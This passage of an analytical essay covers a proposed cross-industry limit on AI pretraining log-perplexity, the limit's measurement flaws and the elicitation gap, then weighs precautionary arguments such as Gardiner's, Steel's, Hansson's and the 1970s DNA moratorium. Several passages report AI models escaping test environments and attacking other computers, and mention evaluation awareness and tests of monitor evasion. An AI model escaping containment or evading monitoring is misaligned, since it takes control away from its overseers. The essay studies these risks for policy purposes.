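His argument about the 0.68 to 0.70 range is inductive. Earlier falls brought abilities that surprised people, so the next fall probably will too. He stresses that it had not been clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same point more bluntly, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted it. He is quoted in thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

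A few past cases give some reason to expect surprises but a poor idea of where they will come. Mowshowitz does not doubt what happened in the chat thread, but he points out that log-perplexity and mathematical ability could have improved together without one causing the other, because nearly everything about these models improves over time. The figure of 0.68 also comes from extrapolating OpenAI's recent progress, not from a theory that ties a particular value to a particular ability. The main support for Pachocki's worry is that the range is close, since going from 0.76 to 0.70 is a smaller step than the one OpenAI took from about 0.90 during 2026.

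Pachocki himself lists four problems with the measure. Scores from different developers are hard to compare, log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out gains made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach (the L∞ of the scaling curve). If that value is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the reducible error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. Pachocki expects small drops near the lowest value to reflect larger gains in intelligence, which would make a limit set there easy to misjudge.

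### Can different companies' scores be compared?

Log-perplexity depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose that one company's software divides 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens, and its model averages 0.8 per token. Another company divides the same code into 200 longer tokens, and its model averages 1.0. Both models have a total error of 200 and predict the code equally well, although the first seems better. Developers can correct for this by reporting

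bits per byte = (N × log-perplexity) / (B × ln 2)

where N is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes. Both models then score about 0.29. The correction does not help if the companies test on different text, or if one of them has trained on more material that resembles the test.

Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test. *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the model also divides text the way OpenAI does, so the two scores are directly comparable. He called this a special case and suggested using bits per byte in the future. A permanent shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret.

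OpenAI's own curve may not be consistent over time either. It is nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then falls steeply during 2026. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and real progress could look like a flat line. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. Hindustan Times describes the test as a fixed snapshot of the company's code, so the scores are also weak evidence of ability in other fields, such as biology.

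Even a consistent score can mislead. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues criticised the measure in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), ten months before Pachocki proposed using it for limits. For example, suppose one model always ranks the correct token first and gives it a probability of 60%. Its log-perplexity is 0.51. A second model gives the correct token 99% in four cases out of five, but in the fifth it ranks a wrong token first and gives the correct one only 20%. The second model makes more mistakes but has a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.33, because it gives the correct token such a high probability in the other four cases.

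A limit on pre-training perplexity would also give developers a reason to make their models score worse on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still consider log-perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

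### The elicitation gap

The most serious objection is that a model can become much more capable while its log-perplexity stays the same. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show this for OpenAI's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives them alongside a capability score from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

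| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason, and they scored 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in log-perplexity. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same log-perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is stronger.

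Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and this comparison is fairer because neither model had the long reasoning training of o1 and o3. Many people nevertheless found GPT-4.5 disappointing in 2025 and took it as a sign that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts the disappointment and reports that GPT-5 then used less computing for pretraining than its predecessor. Researchers at Epoch AI expected the pause in larger runs to be temporary. The steep fall in 2026 suggests they were right about pretraining, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from larger runs.

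The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a developer's tests and the most that people could get it to do. It can last a long time. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports an early example. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%. The model was already available to customers and its weights had not changed, so anyone who had tested it without that sentence would have badly underestimated it.

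The 50-step task shows how tools could do the same. Suppose a released model is 90% reliable per step, and a user adds a program that detects each failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the two tries are independent, the model fails both only 1% of the time, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5% to about 60%. A user with more money could instead run the whole task 200 times with the original model and would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. Both calculations are optimistic, because a model that fails for lack of knowledge will often fail again in the same way, and the user must be able to recognise success.

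Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of those they examined raised test scores as much as using more than five times the computing in training would have. Some required extra training, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Pachocki treats training after pretraining as drawing out abilities a model already has, while Kaplan's figures make it look more like a source of new ability. The distinction hardly matters to a safety team, because in either case the ability can appear without any change in log-perplexity. Timing matters more, because a developer that controls access to a model can test it again when new methods appear and restrict what users do. Once the developer has published the weights, other people can add tools and training, and it cannot take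 the model back.

### The proposed limits

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and on how to attack one another's safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such a model. The proposal responds to uncertainty about which abilities stronger models will have. Developers would set the limits before they could list those abilities, and would need better oversight to cross them, whatever the abilities turned out to be.

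A week later Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. They did not say where that threshold should be. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen if someone broke the rules. Stanciuc (2026) had already noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gave no starting date.

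The first replies from other developers were friendly but did not amount to an agreement. Microsoft supported publishing scores and contributed one. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and he called for urgent safety work. But Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports no commitment from him on perplexity.

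Anthropic gave the most detailed reply on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve since Claude 1 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, notes that the curve includes three unreleased models, and that the one from November has a much lower log-perplexity and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says readers can compare the shape of the two companies' curves but not their height. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects to log-perplexity as the basis for a limit unless other measures make up for its weaknesses. Faisal presents this reply more strongly, as a verdict that the limit would not work.

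He objects partly because the limit could make models less safe. A developer who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into training by reward, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's larger recent models scored lower, and therefore better, on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan himself warns that evaluation awareness complicates these results. He would combine capability scores taken after all training with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He also suggests that a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

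Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the limit, in which nobody would train a model with lower log-perplexity for at least a few months. They concluded that it would be good, though not as good as other proposals for slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. A limit on computing power, an obvious alternative, would not account for the ways developers keep finding to get more from the same computing. According to 机器之心, McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Log-perplexity at least reflects better pretraining methods as well as larger runs.

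Kaplan's preferred tests would have flagged o3, while a limit on log-perplexity would not have. But testers can run those tests only on an existing model, and only for abilities somebody has thought to test. A developer can forecast log-perplexity before a large training run begins, so a limit based on it could stop the run before there is a model to test or misuse.

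## Do precautionary arguments justify acting on an unspecified risk?

Pachocki's proposed limit would have developers hold back before they could list the abilities they were guarding against. People have debated for decades whether acting this early is reasonable, mostly in relation to chemicals, climate and genetic engineering. Their arguments give some support to temporary restraint, provided there is a reason to worry about the particular system and the restraint would not create a comparable danger. They give much less support to an indefinite ban.

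### The precautionary principle

Regulators used to disregard many possible harms because nobody had proved that an activity caused them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease, and notes that proof in such cases often came too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle is meant to prevent such mistakes. Its best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing affordable protection when the environment faces serious or irreversible harm.

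A group of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established how the harm would come about. Whoever wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of proof. This usually means meeting some agreed standard of evidence, though critics sometimes take it to mean proving safety with absolute certainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing for the Cato Institute, points out that the strong version also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

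Every version of the precautionary principle combines a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats these as adjustable, so changing them produces different versions of the principle. The last two rows of the table are his examples.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
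| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use doubt as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof |
| Strict example | Irreversible harm | The harm is possible | Ban the activity |
| Milder example | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence | Use an alternative if feasible |

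Someone who applies the precautionary principle to an unspecified risk can easily name a remedy, such as delaying a model's release, but can say very little about the harm or what is known about it. The Rio version is of limited help because it presupposes a threat. Under it, a company could not argue that it need not act until somebody has proved a danger, but the company could still ask what the danger is supposed to be.

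### The paralysis objection

Sunstein thinks governments should reject the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that it "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky courses forbids all of them.

Surgeons, for example, give patients antibiotics to prevent infection, but heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which also threaten people's health. A strong precautionary principle would require surgeons both to prescribe the drugs and to withhold them. Steel describes the objection as one half of a dilemma. The strong version contradicts itself, while the weak version is so modest that no reasonable person would disagree with it. (The asbestos case suggests that the weak version is less trivial in practice than it looks on paper,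 because officials did treat missing proof as a reason to wait.)

Several replies to Sunstein do little to resolve the contradiction. One is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. This excludes fanciful dangers, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's side effects also meets that minimum, as it certainly does for antibiotic resistance. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, which for a surgeon is infection. Steel answers that there is no good reason to ignore plausible and serious side effects.

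Some philosophers have instead appealed to the common view that it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. That does not help a regulator, because passing a regulation is also an action and may cause harm. It might help a developer that merely withholds its own model, since this looks more like an omission. But the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) pointed out in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* that people can distinguish harming someone from failing to help only if they know what would normally have happened. Stopping research harms the patients it would have saved only if the research would normally have gone ahead. Customers and investors expect an AI company to release its models, while many of the company's critics think it is normal to leave an untested technology in the laboratory.

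### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

A more promising reply is to limit strong precaution to cases in which it makes sense. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in 2006, starting from a rule called maximin. A person who follows maximin looks at the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best:

choose the option a with the highest value of minₛ u(a, s)

where u(a, s) is the value of option a if the world turns out to be in state s. The rule does not need probabilities, so people can use it when they have none.

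Maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case, is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options and two scenarios. Option A is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while option B is worth 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin selects A because its worst case is 6 rather than 5. But if the first scenario has a probability of 99%, A is worth about 7 on average and B about 15, and hardly anyone would give up that much to avoid a slightly worse bad case.

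Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and endorsed maximin only when they all hold:

1. People cannot know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or can know them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

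His everyday example is insurance. A family pays a sum it will hardly miss so that it won't be ruined if the house burns down.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires little sacrifice, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so the case gives no guidance about harder ones. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of precautions used in navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule does. Gardiner would presumably reply to Steel that people rarely agree on whether the conditions hold. He sees the dispute over climate change as largely a disagreement of this kind.

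Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity-aversion means deciding pessimistically because one cannot assign sharp probabilities, so this caution should lessen once researchers supply them. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes as such, and a risk-avoidant person may stay cautious even when the probabilities are known. A safety team that wants to delay a model "until we know more" is relying on the first reason, and should be able to describe what it hopes to learn.

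People who agree to be cautious can still follow conflicting rules. Minimax regret, an alternative to maximin, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances, then chooses the option whose greatest shortfall is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates the conflict with a dying lake. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The treatment would somewhat harm animals that drink from the lake (−5), but the death of the lake would be worse (−12).

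| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Someone who follows maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, leaves the lake alone, while someone who wants to minimise their greatest regret treats it. A decision about whether to withhold a new reasoning model can have the same structure. If the model might have cured a major disease, a person minimising regret counts the loss of that cure against withholding it, while a person following maximin considers only how bad the outcome of each choice could be.

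### Steel's requirements

Steel accepts that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, but he adds two limits on the remedy, consistency and efficiency, which he together calls proportionality. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires people to choose the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

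To apply this, people first choose a safety target and treat failure to meet it as the harm. They then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. In the antibiotics case, "avoid anything that might harm health" fails because it rules out both using the drugs and withholding them. A higher standard of evidence might permit the drugs for operations with a known danger of infection and rule them out for minor ones.

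It is hard to act consistently on unspecified risks. If the rule is to avoid anything that might lead to a catastrophe nobody has thought of, it counts against both releasing a model and withholding it, since either might do so. Avoiding this contradiction means requiring more evidence. A version of the rule that Steel favours requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could lead to catastrophe. An unspecified risk lacks a complete mechanism, so on this version it would not justify phasing out or significantly restricting a model. It might still justify a smaller step, such as delaying release while researchers look for a mechanism.

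Requiring the risk to be of a minimum size creates a different problem. Most defenders of the principle accept that some catastrophic risks are too small to outweigh ordinary benefits. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson proves, using some technical assumptions, that two natural ways of allowing for this are inconsistent with plausible conditions on rational choice.

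Suppose a company ignores any increase in catastrophic risk below a certain size. It might then release a hundred models in turn, each slightly more useful and more dangerous than the one before. It would prefer each new model to its predecessor, because the added risk is too small to count, but it would also prefer the first model to the last, so its preferences would be cyclic.

The company could ignore risk until the total passes a threshold. Its preferences would then no longer be circular, but it could not judge products separately, because two systems might each stay below the threshold and together exceed it. Stefánsson points out that a decision-maker would have to evaluate together every policy or product it will ever consider, which nobody can do. Defenders of the principle can reject one of his conditions, as Steel does. The result still matters to safety teams because they normally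 assess one model at a time.

### Hansson's tests

When nobody can name the harm, the argument for precaution usually rests on the word "could". Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument. It has a simple form:

1. Doing A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore people should not do A.

Hansson was writing about nanotechnology at a time when critics warned of mind-controlling implants and self-copying machines that nobody knew how to build. He accepts that the mere possibility of harm can sometimes justify precaution. If a visitor to an arms factory jokingly puts a newly finished pistol to his head, someone should tell him that it could be loaded, even without any reason to think that it is. The warning is reasonable because the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Stopping research on tiny devices that would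 carry drugs to a diseased organ is different. The devices could turn out to be toxic after many years, but they could also cure people whom existing treatments cannot, so the possibility of harm does not settle whether the research should stop.

Anyone can make up an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. For example, almost any action could start a chain of social conflicts that ends in war. Hansson warns that this can lead people to consider only the possibilities somebody has already mentioned, or to pick those that support what they already believe. He offers two tests.

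The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same action that is at least as plausible and as important. For example, a technology that allows brain implants to control people might also allow implants that let paralysed people move. If the two possibilities are equally plausible and important, they cancel out, and the original argument gives no reason to act either way.

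To apply the test of alternative causes, one asks whether an equally plausible and serious harm could happen without the action. Critics worried that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful technology might do that, including the ones that would receive the money if governments stopped funding nanotechnology. Even if the worry is correct, it is not a reason to single out nanotechnology.

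Stich had used similar reasoning in 1978 against what he called the "doomsday scenario" argument, which holds that society should ban genetic experiments because they could conceivably produce an unstoppable germ. He noted that this argument depends on the moral principle that people should prohibit everything that might end in catastrophe. That principle would rule out almost all scientific research, since the next chemical a laboratory makes could turn out to cause cancer on a vast scale. He compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a person should believe in God because even a small chance of hell is too much to risk. The wager fails if there might instead be a jealous god who damns only Christians. Likewise, giving up genetic research might leave the world unable to adapt its crops quickly when the climate changes, and so cause famine.

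Some arguments pass both tests. To decide how seriously to take them, Hansson suggests considering novelty, interference with complex systems in balance, and whether the effects are limited in space and time. For example, when physicists built more powerful particle colliders, some people feared that the collisions would create a new kind of matter that destroyed the Earth. Such an effect would have had no limits, so the fear deserved attention. But cosmic rays of equal or higher energy have struck the Earth for billions of years, so the collisions were much less novel than they looked, and physicists had good grounds for going ahead.

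A complex system, such as an ecosystem, may absorb many small disturbances and then change abruptly, and people may be unable to restore it. Someone who interferes with it can expect surprises without being able to say what they will be.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Hansson's tests still need a B, however vague. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that people can reason even about possibilities they are unaware of. People can know that their list of possibilities is incomplete, and can include a catch-all item, "something not on the list", in their reasoning.

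Decision-makers can even compare how likely an unforeseen bad outcome is under different options. Stefánsson gives the example of solar geoengineering, deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Because it would be so radical and new, a decision-maker might judge that it makes some unforeseen bad outcome more likely, without being able to assign a probability. The same person might also judge that it reduces the likelihood of a climate catastrophe by more than enough to compensate. Both judgments can rest on incomplete models, general theories and expert opinion, without a list of the unforeseen outcomes.

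Such judgments are easy to get wrong, but so are precise estimates. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, notes that an influential 1975 report predicted one case of core damage per 20,000 reactor-years. After about 15,000 reactor-years, the world had seen ten, or one per 1,500. The estimate was too low by a factor of about 13, even though experts had studied the technology's dangers in detail. Hansson warns against decision rules that exclude whole types of information, and a rule of ignoring every danger that lacks a number would do that.

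A catch-all item for consequences not yet thought of has to include good surprises as well as bad ones, and Stich doubted that anyone could give its probability an objective meaning. People can assign it subjective probabilities, but experts will disagree widely, and somebody has to decide whose to use. In practice, a safety team can usually defend at most a comparison. It might argue that a model whose reasoning people cannot read is more likely to cause an unforeseen disaster than an otherwise similar model whose reasoning they can read.

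### Withholding a reasoning model

Suppose a developer has trained a reasoning model clearly better than any it has released. The developer has no threat model for the new abilities and is deciding whether to withhold the model from the public for six months.

Gardiner's condition about likelihoods is easy to meet, since nobody can give a reliable probability for a harm that nobody has described. Whether the condition about gains is met depends on how long the delay lasts. Over six months, the developer loses revenue and the public waits for whatever good the model would have done. Some of that loss could be permanent, because a patient who dies in the meantime gets nothing from a later cure. But a permanent ban would give up all the model's benefits, including those that nobody has thought of, and most people would care about that a great deal. A defender of a ban would have to claim that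 no benefit could compensate for the possible harm, which is hard to claim about a harm that nobody has named.

Under the next condition, maximin favours withholding a model only if the worst outcome of withholding it is acceptable. Unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, so keeping a model from the public does not guarantee safety if staff still run it with tools and network access. The developer would also have to stop running it or contain it much better. Withholding might also leave the public dependent on a more careless competitor. If releasing and withholding could both end in catastrophe, maximin does not clearly favour either.

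The remaining requirement is that the danger be realistic. "Something terrible that we have not imagined" does not meet it, because people could say this about any invention. The developer could make a stronger case by showing, for instance, that earlier gains of this size brought abilities that nobody had predicted, or that monitors now miss more of what the model is doing. Such evidence makes an unforeseen harm more credible without describing it. Gardiner's conditions do not settle whether the harm is credible enough, so that is a matter of judgment.

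The conditions come close to supporting a six-month delay if the model is properly contained and the benefits can wait, but they do not support a ban. Steel would rightly object that the delay is the easy case, but developers under commercial pressure sometimes get easy decisions wrong.

Hansson's test of alternative effects makes the weakness of the bare argument clearer. The developer argues against releasing the model because doing so can lead to an unforeseen catastrophe. A critic replies that releasing it can also lead to an unforeseen benefit. For example, it might help researchers stop a pandemic or find a safer way to build AI. If nobody can describe either outcome, nobody has grounds for calling one more plausible than the other, and the two arguments cancel out.

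The developer therefore needs an asymmetry between harms and benefits. One possible asymmetry is that most of a model's benefits will still be available after a delay, while some harms cannot be undone, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights. This is a reason to delay the model, but not to withhold it forever. Another possible asymmetry is that people usually have to notice a useful result before they can benefit from it, but a model can do harm that nobody notices. Being less able to monitor a model therefore makes undetected harm more likely without making benefits more likely. Astra's less informative chain of thought supports this argument, whereas its skill at mathematics is evidence for large benefits as much as large harms.

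The test of alternative causes requires the danger to depend on this particular decision. If three competitors already offer models of similar ability, an unforeseen disaster from such models is nearly as likely whether or not the developer adds a fourth, so withholding it achieves little by itself. The precautionary argument is stronger for the first model to reach a new level, or for an agreement that covers all the developers. The argument is also weak if the worry applies equally to every kind of research. Stich noted that work on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA, produced the step that made genetic engineering possible, and that biologists had regarded this work as an unexciting backwater, so nobody who wanted to prevent genetic engineering would have thought to stop it.

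A new reasoning model has some of the features that Hansson treats as warning signs, but the degree varies from case to case. A model may improve only slightly on the previous one in log-perplexity, so novelty has to come from something more specific, such as an unfamiliar architecture or an ability never seen before. The developer can restrict the model or switch it off as long as it stays on the developer's own computers, but its effects have few limits if outsiders can copy the weights. The model affects complex systems when it acts on computer networks or trades in financial markets, but hardly at all when it answers questions from a few mathematicians.

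The two methods reach similar conclusions. A developer with only a rising score and a bad feeling has no good precautionary argument, because the same uncertainty also supports going ahead. A developer that can also show a loss of monitoring has a reasonable argument for delay, tighter containment and not publishing the weights, even with no threat model. Neither method justifies indefinite restrictions. Hansson has since added a further step, in which decision-makers imagine looking back on the decision and choose what they could still defend. A company could fairly easily defend a short delay if the model turned out to be harmless, but would find it harder to explain releasing a model that it could not monitor.

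### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists faced a decision of this kind in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried tumour genes into people. Berg postponed the experiment, even though nobody had seen such bacteria hurt anyone or knew whether they would.

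In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* titled "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked researchers worldwide to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They urged caution about inserting animal DNA more generally, but did not ask biologists to stop all gene splicing. They also called for an international meeting, which was held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California.

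The scientists at Asilomar replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the suspected danger. Experiments that seemed harmless needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Those that seemed more dangerous required sealed facilities and weakened strains of bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against doing a few experiments at all. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

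Their fears were conjectural, but they were less vague than "something we have not thought of". Stich set out what would have to happen for an experiment to cause an epidemic. Researchers would have to make a bacterium that causes disease, it would have to escape, it would have to be able to live in nature, and it would have to compete successfully with microbes that natural selection had already adapted to life there. If each p below is the chance of a step given the steps before it, then

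chance of an epidemic = p(make) × p(escape) × p(survive) × p(compete)

Scientists could measure the probabilities of escape and survival fairly directly. Multiplied together, these set an upper limit on the probability of an epidemic, because no other step could have a probability greater than 1. If one experiment in a hundred led to an escape, and one escaped strain in a hundred could survive, the chance of an epidemic would be at most one in ten thousand per experiment, whatever the experts thought about the other steps. Using weakened bacteria lowered the limit further. Stich thought such estimates could make a rational decision possible, but accepted that no data would help much with consequences nobody had imagined.

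The feared epidemic did not occur. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. In 1995, Berg and the biochemist Maxine Singer wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature more often than they had thought, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed.

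Scientists went on to do far more experiments under looser rules, also without an epidemic, so the strict rules alone do not explain the safety record. This is good evidence that the original danger was small, and in that sense the alarm of 1974 was probably false. James Watson, one of the signatories, later criticized the restrictions.

The moratorium could still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. The scientists had specific reasons to worry about these experiments, because a living organism that escapes can multiply and spread without limit. They paused only some of the work, so most of the benefits were only delayed, and they expected to hold a meeting where they could end the pause. The moratorium therefore does reasonably well on both Gardiner's conditions and Hansson's tests. A permanent ban would have done badly on them, and in hindsight it would have harmed patients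 greatly. The episode also had lasting effects on public debate. EKAH's *Precaution and Ethics*, a report for the Swiss government's advisory committee on biotechnology, traces present-day disputes about the field to the worries scientists raised in the 1970s.

Like the moratorium, Pachocki's proposal comes from inside the field and ties the end of the restraint to better safeguards. However, the biologists worked mostly with public money, and the agencies that funded them could enforce the rules. AI developers compete for customers, and no funder has authority over all of them. The biologists could also weaken their bacteria and still learn what they wanted to know, while AI developers are usually interested in the abilities that cause the worry.

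The biologists were also guarding against an escape that had not yet happened, whereas AI models had already left their test environments and attacked other computers before Pachocki made his proposal. A developer who copied Stich's method in late 2026 could not assume that escape was unlikely, and would have to look for reassurance mostly in the later steps, such as whether an escaped model could keep running and whether anyone would notice.

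## What is the case for waiting until a risk is specified?

People who want to wait can accept that a stronger model may do harm and still object that precautions take money and time now, that nobody can design a safeguard against a harm nobody has described, and that people stop listening after too many false alarms. This is a good argument against expensive restrictions, such as a halt to training, but a much weaker one against quick, inexpensive measures that would help people find out what the danger is.

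### If-then commitments

The most developed plan for waiting is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky (2024) describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer commits that if an AI model has capability X, it will delay release or further development until risk mitigations Y are in place. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. His main example involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to ensure that determined users could not get such advice and that terrorists could not steal the model's weights.

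People who disagree about when AI will gain a dangerous ability can still agree to require safeguards once tests detect it. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects to pay for little more than some tests, while someone who expects it next year expects the safeguards next year. The developer also learns which safeguards to start building.

A rough calculation shows when waiting is the better choice. Suppose a precaution costs c and fully prevents a harm of size H. The dangerous ability appears with probability q, and tests costing t reveal it in time with probability d. If an ability that the tests miss always leads to the harm, then

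cost of acting now = c

expected cost of waiting = t + q × d × c + q × (1 − d) × H

In one example, c is 100, t is 5, q is 10% and H is 2,000. If the tests catch the ability 95% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 24.5, about a quarter of the loss from acting now. If they catch it only 40% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 129. For these numbers, waiting has the lower expected loss as long as the tests catch the ability more than about 55% of the time.

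If-then commitments cover only abilities that somebody has listed. Nobody tests for an unlisted ability, so d is close to zero. Karnofsky concedes that risks nobody has thought of might matter more than the ones people are preparing for. His partial answer is that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, so preparing for the listed dangers gives some protection against the others. This is convincing for any danger that begins with a theft, but less so for a model that breaks out of its developer's tests, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

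A developer could also choose a more general tripwire. Pachocki's proposed limit is close to an if-then commitment that requires better monitoring at a given level of log-perplexity. It covers abilities nobody has listed, but it may also stop a developer whose model has no dangerous new ability.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It describes tripwires people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system behaving in ways that look deceptive, and argues that models have since crossed or nearly crossed all of them without any pause. The argument suggests that people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them, and that a written commitment helps with this only if somebody enforces it. It is a little unfair, though, because anyone picking tripwires in hindsight can pick ones that models have already crossed. Karnofsky,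 who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and thinks governments will eventually have to regulate.

### The demand for evidence

Other people want governments to wait for better evidence. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. It warns that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. A law aimed at the wrong danger takes up political attention and may be hard to repeal.

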